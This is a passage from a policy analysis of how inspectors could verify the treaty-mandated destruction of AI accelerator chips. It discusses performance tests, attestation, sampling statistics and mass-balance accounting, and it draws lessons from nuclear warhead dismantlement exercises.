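The simplest check is to look up the module's serial number in the declared register. This catches undeclared modules and modules submitted twice, and it reveals only what the host has already listed. But someone could put the label from a declared module on a different one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for random inspections of AI chips, notes that makers often burn a serial number into the chip as well, so an inspector who powers up the module can compare the two. The register also needs an independent check. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, US export records show what a customer has bought over time, not what it has now, so inspectors would want the makers' shipping records alongside the host's own inventory.

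Next, the inspector can remove the heat sink, look at the package and weigh the module. Nobody seems to have published a trial of weighing or X-raying accelerators for this purpose, so the following is inferred from how modules are built. Weighing exposes crude dummies, particularly if the inspector has a genuine module for comparison, and reveals nothing sensitive. It is almost useless for detecting missing silicon, because a single HBM stack weighs less than 0.2 grams, about as much as a smear of thermal paste. A forger can also match the weight with blank silicon.

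An X-ray reveals empty packages and missing memory. Telling one model from another takes more care, because the A100's logic die measures 826 square millimeters and the H100's 814, and both chips have six positions for memory around the die. An X-ray also can't show whether a chip works, so a well-made blank with the right solder bumps would pass. Packaging firms already use nonworking samples of this kind to set up their production lines. The host could also practice passing the inspection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI data centers, warns that a state can test its attacks in secret on replicas of the inspectors' equipment. An X-ray reveals nothing new about a chip on public sale, but it may show more of an unsold design than the host is willing to let inspectors see.

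Recent accelerators can also prove their identity cryptographically, which engineers call attestation. Each chip contains a secret key, and the maker can supply a matching public key. The inspector powers up the module and sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The number is new each time, so a forger can't reuse a recorded answer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and attestation for confirmation. Attestation catches ordinary dummies, relabeled older models and most dead chips, while revealing little more than the model and its software version. Many older accelerators don't support attestation.

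Someone who extracts the secret key can build a dummy that answers correctly. Scher and Thiergart identify the same weakness in chips that report their own location. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat attestation, but notes that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that a later inspection would reveal. This doesn't help against substitution, because the host keeps the damaged chip and hands over the dummy. A host could also leave the key in the genuine accelerator and hide a radio in the dummy, which would send the inspector's number to the accelerator and return the signature. A shielded room would block the radio.

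The maker may also be in the host's own country. Nvidia could in principle certify keys for dummies if the US government ordered it to, and Chinese inspectors could not tell from the signature. *A system overview* doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist their own governments. Its design never relies on keys, seals or physical fingerprints as the only defense against counterfeits.

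A short performance test doesn't depend on anyone's key. The inspectors mount the module in a server they brought, with no network connection, and give it work that only a genuine accelerator could finish in time. For example, the module could multiply pairs of random matrices, each with 16,384 rows and columns. One multiplication takes about 8.8 trillion operations, which an H100 can do in roughly 9 milliseconds at its rated speed and an A100 in about three times as long. The module does this thousands of times, sending a short digest of each result as soon as it is ready, and the inspectors then ask for a few of the full results.

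The inspector can check the answers on an ordinary laptop, without an accelerator. If the module returns *C* as the product of matrices *A* and *B*, the inspector picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes about a second because each step multiplies a matrix by a single column. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, so the chance of it passing ten such checks is less than one in a thousand. Using whole numbers avoids disputes about rounding.

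The test should also cover memory, because a host might remove some of the HBM but leave enough for the arithmetic. The inspector can fill all 80 gigabytes with random data and time the module reading it back, which should take under 0.03 seconds. An H100 with one dead or missing stack would be 16 gigabytes short. The main way to cheat is to have another machine do the calculation, so the shielded room is still necessary. The inspector should also monitor the power supply, because an H100 under full load draws about 700 watts, and a dummy that only relays answers would draw far less unless it contained a heater. The test reveals the chip's speed and memory, which Nvidia publishes but the owner of a secret design might not want to disclose.

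*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends combining imperfect tools whose weaknesses differ. These checks complement each other fairly well. For instance, a blank package of the right weight fails the performance test, and an X-ray would probably show a hidden radio. If inspectors can afford only one of the expensive checks, it should be the performance test. When a module with an H100's performance and memory is shredded, the host loses an H100's worth of hardware even if the module's identity is forged, but it loses much less if the identity is genuine and the memory doesn't work. Identity matters mainly for the register, because inspectors also need to know which accelerators are left.

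Someone could still swap a module after it has passed the test, so the test bench should be close to the shredder, with no door or storage room in between. Avellar and Grunewald describe a system from nuclear inspections that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. They also recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that the second camera records anyone who tampers with the first.

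### How many modules to test

Shavit estimates that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, mostly to check what they had been used for. At that rate, a million modules would take up to 1,000 inspector-years. A simpler test on a production line would go faster, but inspectors would probably still want to read the label on every module and run the full set of checks on only a random sample.

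Suppose a share *p* of a large batch is fake. A module picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* random picks miss every fake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. If 1 percent of the batch is fake, this takes 299 tests. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 300 tests work about as well for a million modules as for 50,000.

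But 1 percent of a million modules is 10,000 accelerators. Shavit estimates that a projected training run for a trillion-parameter model would take 1.47 million H100-days at full rated speed, so 10,000 H100s could finish it in about 150 days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the rated speed, so a year is more realistic. A host that secretly kept that many accelerators would defeat much of the agreement's purpose.

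The negotiators should therefore first decide how many missing accelerators would matter, *k*, and calculate the number of tests from that. In a stock of *N* modules the share is *k*/*N*, so the inspector needs about 3*N*/*k* tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, since a data center for frontier training needs a great many chips. That is reasonable if *k* is in the thousands, but others would set *k* much lower. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, wrote that the number of AI chips smuggled into China each year should ideally be in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI lab needs. Under the treaty drafts, monitoring applies to clusters with a capacity of about 16 H100s or more.

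| Missing accelerators that would matter | Share of a million | Tests for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,500 |
| 16 | 0.0016% | 171,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 950,000 |

The last three rows account for inspectors not testing the same module twice, which matters once the sample is a sizable part of the stock. A limit of 1,000 looks practical even at Shavit's pace, since 3,000 tests would take three inspector-years. For a limit of 16, testing every module would probably be simpler.

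Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates a much lower cost. It estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million exported chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year. In each inspection, an auditor visits a whole site, counts the servers and looks closely at a few. The estimate presumably assumes that a visit reveals whether chips are missing, which would not be true of a warehouse full of convincing dummies.

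The formula also assumes that the test always recognizes a fake. If it recognizes one only with probability *d*, the inspector needs about 3/(*pd*) tests, so a test that catches half the fakes doubles the sample to 600. If the prosecutors are right, *d* was close to zero for the labels in the warehouse, and the auditors would have learned no more from checking all 2,107 servers that way than from checking ten. A small sample of performance tests is therefore more useful than a much larger check of serial numbers.

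The sample must also be random and unpredictable to the host. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections at random times, with inspectors choosing chips by their unique identifiers. At a destruction site, the host could lock the day's modules in racks and hand over the list of serial numbers before the inspector draws the sample. If the work takes months, testing a fixed fraction *f* of each day's modules is simplest, because the chance that all *k* fakes go undetected is then (1 − *f*)^*k*, however the host spreads them out. Testing 0.3 percent gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 fakes.

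Inspectors should apply that fraction across the whole country. Shavit warns that a government could have several firms each contribute a few chips to one forbidden training run. A government could split up a substitution scheme in the same way. If ten firms each had 100,000 modules and kept back 100 by substituting fakes, an inspector who ran 300 tests at one firm would have only a 26 percent chance of finding a fake.

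Modules still waiting for destruction need checking too, since the host could sell or move them while inspectors watch others being destroyed. Avellar and Grunewald propose that export officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Treaty inspectors could similarly require the host to bring randomly chosen modules to the test bench ahead of schedule. Whoever receives the modules has to run the same tests on them, because Avellar and Grunewald expect some owners to send replicas or swap serial numbers.

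A 95 percent chance of detection may be more than deterrence requires. An inspector needs to find only one fake to catch a government that wants to remain in the agreement. According to *A system overview*, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a host would lose four times as much by getting caught as it hoped to gain, a detection chance just above 25 percent is enough. With 1,000 fakes among a million chips, that takes about 290 tests, compared with 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. However, a government that expected a secret stock of accelerators to give it a decisive lead in AI might not be deterred by any penalty. A high detection rate would then be useful mainly for giving other states time to respond.

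### Counting broken accelerators

A module that fails the performance test may be a fake or simply a dead accelerator. *A system overview* describes a similar problem with technical faults in monitoring systems. Detection deters less if a cheat can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as cheating will lead to false accusations that soon destroy the agreement. Real failures will be common enough to matter. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a stock of a million would need 4,500 replacements a year, and commercial fleets that run harder may lose more.

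If broken accelerators count toward a destruction quota, a host will hand them in first and keep more working ones. Suppose a host declares a million accelerators, of which 20,000 are dead, and has to destroy 30 percent. It could submit the 20,000 dead ones and 280,000 good ones, leaving it with 700,000 that work. If the agreement excluded dead accelerators from both the starting total and the quota, the host would have to destroy 30 percent of 980,000 and would keep 686,000. Counting the dead ones therefore leaves it with 14,000 more working accelerators. It also gives the host a reason to save up broken accelerators, or to buy scrap abroad and relabel it.

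Leaving broken accelerators out of the accounts would be worse, because the host could then report working ones as failures and keep them. Article V, paragraph 7 of the treaty drafts closes that loophole, but it doesn't address quotas, because neither draft has any.

The two problems have different solutions, so an agreement with a quota could keep two counts. Every accelerator, working or not, would stay on the register until inspectors had watched its destruction. Only those that passed the performance test immediately before destruction would count toward the quota. This would be a small burden on an honest host. At the failure rate in Illinois, fewer than one module in 2,000 would fail during a month's wait for the shredder, and the host would have to replace it with a working one. The annex would have to set a pass mark for partly broken modules, such as an H100 with one dead HBM stack.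 It could give partial credit, but requiring nearly full speed and memory would leave less to argue about.

Fakes would then be hardest to detect among the modules that the host declares dead. A dead accelerator can't sign a number or multiply matrices, so the inspector has to rely on its label, weight and X-ray image, and a good dummy can pass all three checks. The problem would remain even if an agreement required the destruction of every accelerator and so had no quota to manipulate.

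Technicians can catch dummies in this group by opening a random sample of the dead modules in a laboratory and checking under a microscope for a real logic die and real memory. The host would have to accept what this reveals about the design. The group is small, so the sample can be small too. If 100 of 4,500 supposedly dead modules were dummies, examining about 130 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

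Inspectors couldn't tell with a microscope if the host had bought genuine dead H100s as scrap and submitted them in place of working ones. An unusually high number of reported failures might reveal the substitution. Chance alone would rarely move an expected 4,500 failures by more than about 200, but real failure rates also depend on age, cooling and workload, so even 6,000 would justify questions rather than an accusation. Inspectors would learn more if hosts had to report each failure within days and let someone seal the dead module immediately. To pass off scrap as its own failures, a host would then have to invent them one at a time over several years, and the inspector sealing each module could ask to see the server it came from.

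## Witnessing destruction without revealing chip designs

An inspector has to get close to an accelerator to tell it from a dummy, and that inspector may work for the host's main rival. Arms control negotiators have long faced the same problem. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. As Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, inspections offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage. A host that fears spying may hide so much that an inspection proves nothing, so the two sides have to agree beforehand on what inspectors may see.

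### What a host may want to hide

A rival that obtained the circuit layout of a logic die could copy parts of it and search it for security flaws in chips of the same model that the host keeps in service. Packaging methods are also valuable, because few firms can reliably bond large dies and HBM stacks.

Keys and firmware matter mainly while other chips of the same model are still running. A key that belongs to one chip is useless to a spy once that chip is in fragments, but a key shared by a whole model, for instance to decrypt its firmware, would stay useful until the last chip of that model was gone. Scher and Thiergart consider it unclear how well Nvidia has protected the H100's private key.

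Leftover data is easier to deal with. HBM loses its contents within an hour of losing power. The small flash chips on the board keep their data without power, but the host can remove or erase them. The layout of the site is harder to hide from a visitor, and a data center's guard posts, power supply and network connections would interest a saboteur.

Few physical details of a chip are still secret once it is on open sale. The TechInsights analysis of the B300's memory, for instance, covers the density of the vertical connections, the bonding materials, the chemistry of the underfill and how Micron cuts its dies apart.

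Outsiders can learn less about chips that a company builds for its own data centers. Google, for example, has long rented out time on its TPUs while keeping the hardware. Renters can measure a TPU's speed and memory, but they can't X-ray it or slice it open. A military chip could be even more secret, since outsiders may not know how fast it is or even that it exists.

| What the host may want to hide | Chip on open sale | In-house or military chip | Simplest protection |
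|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit layout | Little left to hide | Serious concern | Cover the module until it is in fragments |
| Packaging methods | Little left to hide | Serious concern | Cover the module until it is in fragments |
| Speed and memory | Public | Public if rented out, otherwise a concern | Show only a pass or fail |
| Keys and firmware | Concern while the model stays in service | Concern while the model stays in service | Use special test firmware, then shred the chip |
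| Data in memory | Serious until wiped | Serious until wiped | Cut the power and remove flash chips |
| Site layout | Depends on the site | Often serious | Destroy the modules elsewhere |

Secrecy is a small problem for most of the world's accelerators because they are Nvidia products that anyone with enough money can buy, or once could. A host might still claim that every module is sensitive, because covers and restrictions also make cheating easier. An annex could prevent this by listing the models on open sale and prohibiting covers for them.

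### Managed access

Under managed access, the host lets inspectors into a sensitive place but controls what they see and do. The best-known rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which covers inspections that one state demands because it suspects another of cheating. The inspected state may clear papers off desks, log off its computers and cover equipment. It may limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to search only a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose.

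In return, the inspected state must allow as much access as it can, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to a violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

That duty would be useful at a chip-destruction site, because a host that covered a module would have to prove in some other way what was underneath. The limit on chemical analysis also has a close parallel, which is a chip test that reveals the answer to one agreed question and nothing else. But the Convention's procedure is for sites that the host built for some other purpose, where inspectors may wait up to 108 hours to get in. The parties to a chip agreement could design a building just for destruction, so the host could keep unrelated secrets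 out of it. Scher and colleagues leave room for this in the notes to their treaty draft, where they write that more sensitive facilities might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners.

When the United States and Russia counted warheads under the New START treaty, the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the objects inside. Inspectors could count the objects without learning their technical characteristics, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. A soft cover over a tray of modules would similarly show their number and rough shape. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the two countries no longer have a treaty under which to practice this.

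### Rehearsals with imaginary warheads

The most detailed public account of witnessing a secret object's destruction comes from a series of exercises by Britain and Norway. In June 2009 Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed country dismantling a bomb, and Britain played inspectors from "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons. The bomb was a mock-up with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

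*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the precautions that hosts and inspectors took. The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, searched them with a metal detector and issued numbered notepads, which they collected and read afterward. Officially, the inspectors also changed into the hosts' clothing. The inspectors swept the rooms with radiation monitors, then closed containers and doors with seals marked with glitter in glue. Nobody can reproduce a random pattern of glitter, so comparing two photographs shows whether someone has replaced the seal. Cameras covered the ceilings and the exits that nobody was supposed to use.

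The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process, but they couldn't confirm that the first object had been a bomb of the declared type. The two governments call this the "initialization problem". The exercise also revealed practical problems. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts had covered some tools needed for the dismantling, and the two governments didn't solve the problem that an unsealed cover could have hidden a container for smuggling material out.

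In December 2010, Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles at a British nuclear weapons site, where the hosts had instructions to put security first. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no plans of the building and no information about how the containers were made. They left without knowing by what routes someone could divert material or whether their seals would work on the containers. So a host can follow the procedures and still prevent any useful verification. The two governments advise hosts to decide beforehand which secrets they can disclose. But after a later multinational exercise, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concluded that existing ideas should make monitored dismantlement possible, despite tough remaining challenges.

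Searches, escorts and glitter seals would all work for accelerators, and the chain of custody could be much shorter. Dismantling the mock bomb took several days and several containers, whereas a module can go from the test bench to the shredder in minutes. But the radiation sweeps have no equivalent, because an accelerator that is switched off emits nothing distinctive. A detector can help show that a closed toolbox contains no plutonium, but to check for accelerators, inspectors would have to X-ray or open every box, cart and tool that left the room.

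### Information barriers

An information barrier measures a sensitive object but shows the inspector only a pass or fail. The British and Norwegian version connects a radiation detector to a simple computer with two lights. In 2009 a green light meant that the expected radioactive material was present, and a red light meant that it was absent or that there was too little of it. The computer deleted the measurements immediately. By 2015 the designers had programmed it to determine whether plutonium was weapons-grade by checking whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeded an agreed value. They had also tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland.

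A single light is easy to fake, so both countries designed the device together. They built it from ordinary commercial components, in modules that can be separated. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module for a spare, then take the original away to examine. After the measurement, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the secret data.

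An information barrier for accelerators could use the performance test instead of a radiation detector. The module would run the test in a closed cabinet, and a small jointly designed computer would turn a light green only if the module passed. The host could write the software that runs on its secret chip, and the inspector wouldn't need to read it, because software that returned wrong answers would fail the test.

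This evidence is better than any that inspectors can get from a warhead. An accelerator matters because of what it can compute, and the test measures that directly. Detecting weapons-grade plutonium in a box doesn't prove that the box contains a bomb, because the plutonium could be just a lump of metal.

The barrier can't hide everything, because someone has to set the minimum speed a chip must reach to pass. Norway and the United Kingdom met the same limit when their device couldn't check for a minimum mass of plutonium unless the host declared one. A host could keep a chip's true speed secret by declaring a much lower one, but if the agreement required it to destroy a certain amount of computing capacity, it would then have to destroy more chips. For example, if a military chip is as fast as two H100s and the host declares it as one, the host would get credit for only one H100 per chip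 and would have to destroy twice as many chips.

### Comparison with a trusted item

Inspectors can also compare each object with a trusted reference object, often called a template, instead of measuring one property. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), an ideal test must pass every real warhead, fail every fake and reveal nothing else. The paper also warns that the whole method depends on the template being genuine. If the host supplies a fake template, identical fakes will match it.

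Recording an image of a warhead, even inside an information barrier, creates a secret that someone might extract. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this in 2014. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a method from computer science for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, explains the idea with photographic film:

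1. The host secretly exposes two films to the negative of the template's X-ray-like image and seals each film in a box.
2. The inspector decides which box to put behind the template and which to put behind the object under test.
3. Radiation passes through each object and adds a positive image to the negative.
4. If the object matches the template, positive and negative cancel out, and both films come out a uniform gray.

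A gray film contains no picture, so the inspector learns only that the objects match. A cheating host could prepare one film to suit its fake and the other to suit the template, but it would have to guess where the inspector would put each box, and would be right half the time. After ten rounds with fresh films, the chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,024.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment with a version of this idea. Neutrons create visible bubbles in the detectors. If a detector behind the genuine object should gain 400 bubbles and the agreed total is 1,200, the host secretly starts it with about 800. Every detector behind a matching object then ends up near 1,200, whatever the object's shape. The system uses no electronics, so there is no recording to steal. A matching object gave the expected result,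 but random variation in a count of 1,200 is about 35 bubbles, or 3 percent, so a subtle substitution could escape notice. The researchers called for tests with more bubbles and with real nuclear materials.

Other groups have tried to detect fakes with the right shape but the wrong isotopes. Nuclear resonance fluorescence does this by exciting atomic nuclei, which then emit light at energies specific to each isotope. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulates a method that uses fairly slow neutrons, and says that the effect of natural differences between genuine objects still needs study.

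Template comparison would be easier to set up for accelerators than for warheads. The performance test can confirm that a reference module is genuine, which largely solves the initialization problem. The inspector could also pick the reference module at random from a working data center.

The zero-knowledge version is less promising for chips. The solder bumps inside a package are far less than a millimeter across, so the package and the prepared film would have to be aligned very precisely. Genuine packages also differ slightly, for instance in the bubbles trapped in their solder. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a dummy with blank silicon. These are inferences, since nobody seems to have tried the method on a chip. For working modules, the performance test is simpler and gives stronger evidence.

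Dead modules of a secret design are the hardest case, because they can't run the test and examining them under a microscope would expose the design. Software behind an information barrier could compare microscope images of a dead chip with images of a reference chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a related task, checking a scanned chip against its design files, as an unsolved research problem. Comparing two scans should be easier, because the software wouldn't have to work out what the circuits do. Until someone builds such a system, a host could give up any credit for these chips, keep them under seal and destroy them last, when their designs are older and less valuable.

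### One batch, step by step

Suppose a host has to destroy 200 working accelerators of an in-house design. The following procedure combines the tools above. No state has tried it, and the details are a proposal based on the warhead exercises and how accelerators work.

1. The two sides choose the machines together. For each sensitive device, such as the test computer, the host supplies ten identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random to use, seal it and take five others apart. A host that rigs one copy has a one-in-ten chance of getting it into use. Rigging more copies lowers its chances, because the inspectors are likely to find one.
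2. The host wipes the modules at its own data center. It disconnects them for at least an hour, removes its working firmware and installs a version made for the test. It leaves each chip's identity key in place if the inspectors will need it. It also takes off the heat sinks.
3. The host puts each module in a thin opaque plastic tray with a window over the serial number. Inspectors seal the trays and check the seals again when they arrive at the destruction building, which is away from the data center. The host searches the inspectors, and the inspectors search the empty building.
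4. A host technician puts a tray into the test cabinet, closes the door and connects the module through built-in gloves. The cabinet provides cooling and blocks radio signals. Both sides see the pass or fail light.
5. The technician closes the tray and takes it out. The inspectors look inside the cabinet to make sure that it is empty and weigh the tray to make sure that the module is still in it.
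6. The tray and module go into the disintegrator together, so nobody uncovers the module after the test. Inspectors watch the feed slot and the outlet live, in person or on screens. They can also watch the motor's power draw, which should jump when the knives hit something solid.
7. The host spreads some of the fragments on a lit table behind glass. The inspectors measure them through a weak magnifier.
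8. When the batch is finished, the inspectors look inside the machine and search the room for modules before anyone removes anything.

The procedure covers the modules rather than the machines, which contain no secrets, so inspectors can look inside the machines whenever they are empty. This avoids the covered-tool problem from the British and Norwegian exercise. The package also stays on its board, because sawing it out would mean more handling of an object that the inspectors can't see. This requires a larger disintegrator that can take a whole module.

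Inspectors could look at 2-millimeter fragments of a secret chip without learning its design. A magnifier that resolves a twentieth of a millimeter is enough to measure the fragments, but it can't show the finest wires on a modern chip, which are more than a thousand times smaller than that. An electron microscope could still reveal much of the layout, so the host would keep the fragments and make inspectors change their clothes before leaving, in case they carried dust. These precautions would be unnecessary for H100s, so inspectors could bring their own server for the test, handle the modules freely and take fragments home.

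### Where each side has to trust the other

The procedure depends most on trust at the test cabinet. The inspectors have to trust that a green light means a real accelerator passed the test, and the host has to trust that the computer controlling the light hasn't recorded anything about the chip. Neither can check everything, and whichever side handles the computer last before the test could tamper with it. The inspectors could add a recorder, or the host could rig the light. After the test, the computer has processed secret data, so the host won't want the inspectors to take it away.

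Choosing the computer at random from ten copies reduces the risk for the inspectors. The host can protect itself by feeding the part that processed the data into the disintegrator at the end of the day. But that would also destroy any evidence of rigging, so the inspectors would have to rely on their earlier checks.

An American and British exercise shows how easily cooperation can break down at this point. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how, in 2010 and 2011, the United States played "Tachonia", which sent monitors, and Britain played "Avalonia", which was giving up a warhead. The monitors assumed that they could examine the equipment and reject it without giving reasons. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a mistake in those checks could make an honest country appear to be cheating. According to the Federation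 of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and the hosts began to doubt the monitors' sincerity. This happened between close allies acting out a script, so American and Chinese officials would probably need written rules on who may examine each device, when, and what reasons they have to give for rejecting it.

### Who should watch

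Scher and Thiergart suggest that checking new chip designs for hidden flaws might involve "a small contingent of experts from each country" under strong information security. They were discussing chips in development, but an agreement could use the same kind of group at a destruction site, perhaps after each government had vetted the other's candidates.

Using a small group of expert inspectors limits how many people see anything secret, and experts are better than ordinary inspectors at spotting a convincing fake. But their expertise also lets them recognize good design ideas, which they will remember. An article in Lawfare makes this point about inspections of AI systems. Both sides can read a computer program in full to confirm that it keeps only the information it needs, which they can't do with a human inspector. The article describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined,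 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another.

As a partial remedy, inspectors could live on site with little outside contact, an idea Scher and Thiergart mention in another context. This could delay a leak, but the inspectors would eventually go home. For challenge inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. Neutral inspectors would have less reason to steal designs, but a rival government might not believe them if they reported no violations.

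Experts from both sides would be most useful before the work starts, when they could design the cabinet and take apart its spare copies without seeing a secret chip. Technicians could then witness the daily destruction by reading serial numbers, watching a light and measuring fragments. The experts would need to see a secret chip only in unusual cases, such as a disputed batch of dead modules.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, draws lessons from nuclear verification for people working on AI. Panda and McKeon distinguish the International Atomic Energy Agency's work, which checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays civilian, from arms control between rivals, where each party checks that the other respects agreed limits. Witnessed destruction is mostly like arms control, while monitoring the remaining accelerators is closer to the agency's work. They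 also argue that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to strong verification, and warn against planning around the worst case.

That warning about worst-case thinking applies to both hosts and inspectors at a destruction site. A host that treats every glimpse of a module as a disaster will repeat the 2010 exercise, and an inspector who demands certainty will ask for access that no host can grant. But a few thousand hidden accelerators might matter a great deal, which makes worst-case thinking harder to dismiss. Inspectors therefore have good reason to insist on the performance test, even if they concede on covers and cameras.

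Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds a reason to begin with easy cases, which is that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. The equivalent for chips would be a joint trial with a few hundred retired A100s, in which the two governments could test the cabinet, the covers and the rules for examining equipment without putting a secret design at risk.

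## Accounting for the residue and certifying the result

When the disintegrator stops, the inspectors have a bin of fragments, a record of weights and a list of serial numbers. They can no longer test the accelerators by running calculations on them, so they have to use the fragments to infer anything they didn't check beforehand. Nobody seems to have published tests on the residue of accelerators. The estimates below combine the H100's dimensions with accounting methods from nuclear inspections.

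### What fragments can show

Fragment size is the simplest thing to check. If any piece in the inspectors' samples exceeds the limit, the operator replaces the screen and runs the batch again.

An ordinary microscope can also show what kind of silicon went into the machine. A fragment of a logic die has fine patterns on one face, a fragment of an HBM stack has layers along its edge, and blank silicon from a dummy has neither. A technician may have to clean off some resin first. If 1 percent of the modules contained blank silicon, about 1 percent of the silicon fragments would be blank. Examining 300 fragments would then give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one blank, by the same formula that applies to sampling whole modules. This holds only if the bin is well mixed, because the pieces of one module tend to land close together. The microscope can't show whether a chip ever worked,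 and at low magnification the circuits of a worthless old processor look much like an H100's.

Missing memory is harder to detect. HBM makes up about 40 percent of the silicon area in an H100, excluding the interposer. If a host had removed the memory from a tenth of its modules, that share would fall to about 38 percent. Inspectors would have to classify about 4,000 fragments to distinguish 38 percent from 40 percent with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. Stacks that split into separate layers would distort the count further. The memory test before shredding detects missing memory in under a second per module.

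A chemical assay measures how much of each element the residue contains. A load of plain steel or aluminum would fail because it would have too little copper and gold. But most of an accelerator's copper is in the circuit board and any attached heat sink, so a dummy on a genuine board could pass. Measuring total silicon would not reliably expose the dummy, because the board's glass fiber contains silicon as well as the dies. A board with 100 grams of glass fiber (an assumed figure) has about 25 grams of silicon in the glass, roughly ten times as much as the logic die and HBM together, so the total would change little if every die were missing. X-ray diffraction can distinguish crystalline silicon from glass, but 2 grams of it in a one-kilogram module is only 0.2 percent, which is difficult for routine instruments to detect.

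### Counting and weighing

A mass balance compares what went into the machine with what came out. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry on nuclear accounting, gives the formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start, X is what arrives, Y is what leaves, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF, or material unaccounted for, is the amount that should be present but isn't. For a disintegrator, X is the weight of the modules, Y is the weight of the residue, and PB and PE are the weights of the dust and fragments inside the machine before and after the run.

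Even an honest host will rarely find that the residue weighs exactly as much as the modules did. Scales are imperfect, the knives shed steel into the residue, and the exhaust filters trap dust. If a host destroys 10,000 modules and the overall weighing error has a standard deviation of 0.1 percent, one standard deviation equals the weight of 10 modules.

Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. A common target in nuclear safeguards is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 95 percent chance of detecting a real loss. Setting the alarm at 1.64 standard deviations, or about 16 modules, keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. A loss then has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 33 modules, to have a 95 percent chance of being detected.

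A treaty might need fewer false alarms, since each one could lead to an accusation against a major power. If inspectors raised the alarm level to 3.3 standard deviations, an honest host would trigger it only about once in 2,000 balances, but a host that kept back 33 modules would have an even chance of escaping notice.

| Missing modules | Chance of an alarm set at 16 modules | Chance of an alarm set at 33 modules |
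|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 26% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 33 | 95% | 50% |
| 50 | More than 99.9% | 96% |

Thirty-three H100s are already about twice as many as the treaty drafts allow in an unmonitored cluster. The problem grows with the size of the program, since an error of 0.1 percent in a million modules is 1,000 modules.

Repeated measurements reduce random error but generally not systematic error, such as that from a badly calibrated scale, according to *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), a manual for nuclear accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories. If workers weigh 10,000 modules in 100 lots, random errors of 0.1 percent per lot partly cancel, leaving a total error of about one module. A scale that always reads 0.1 percent too low makes the total too low by 10 modules.

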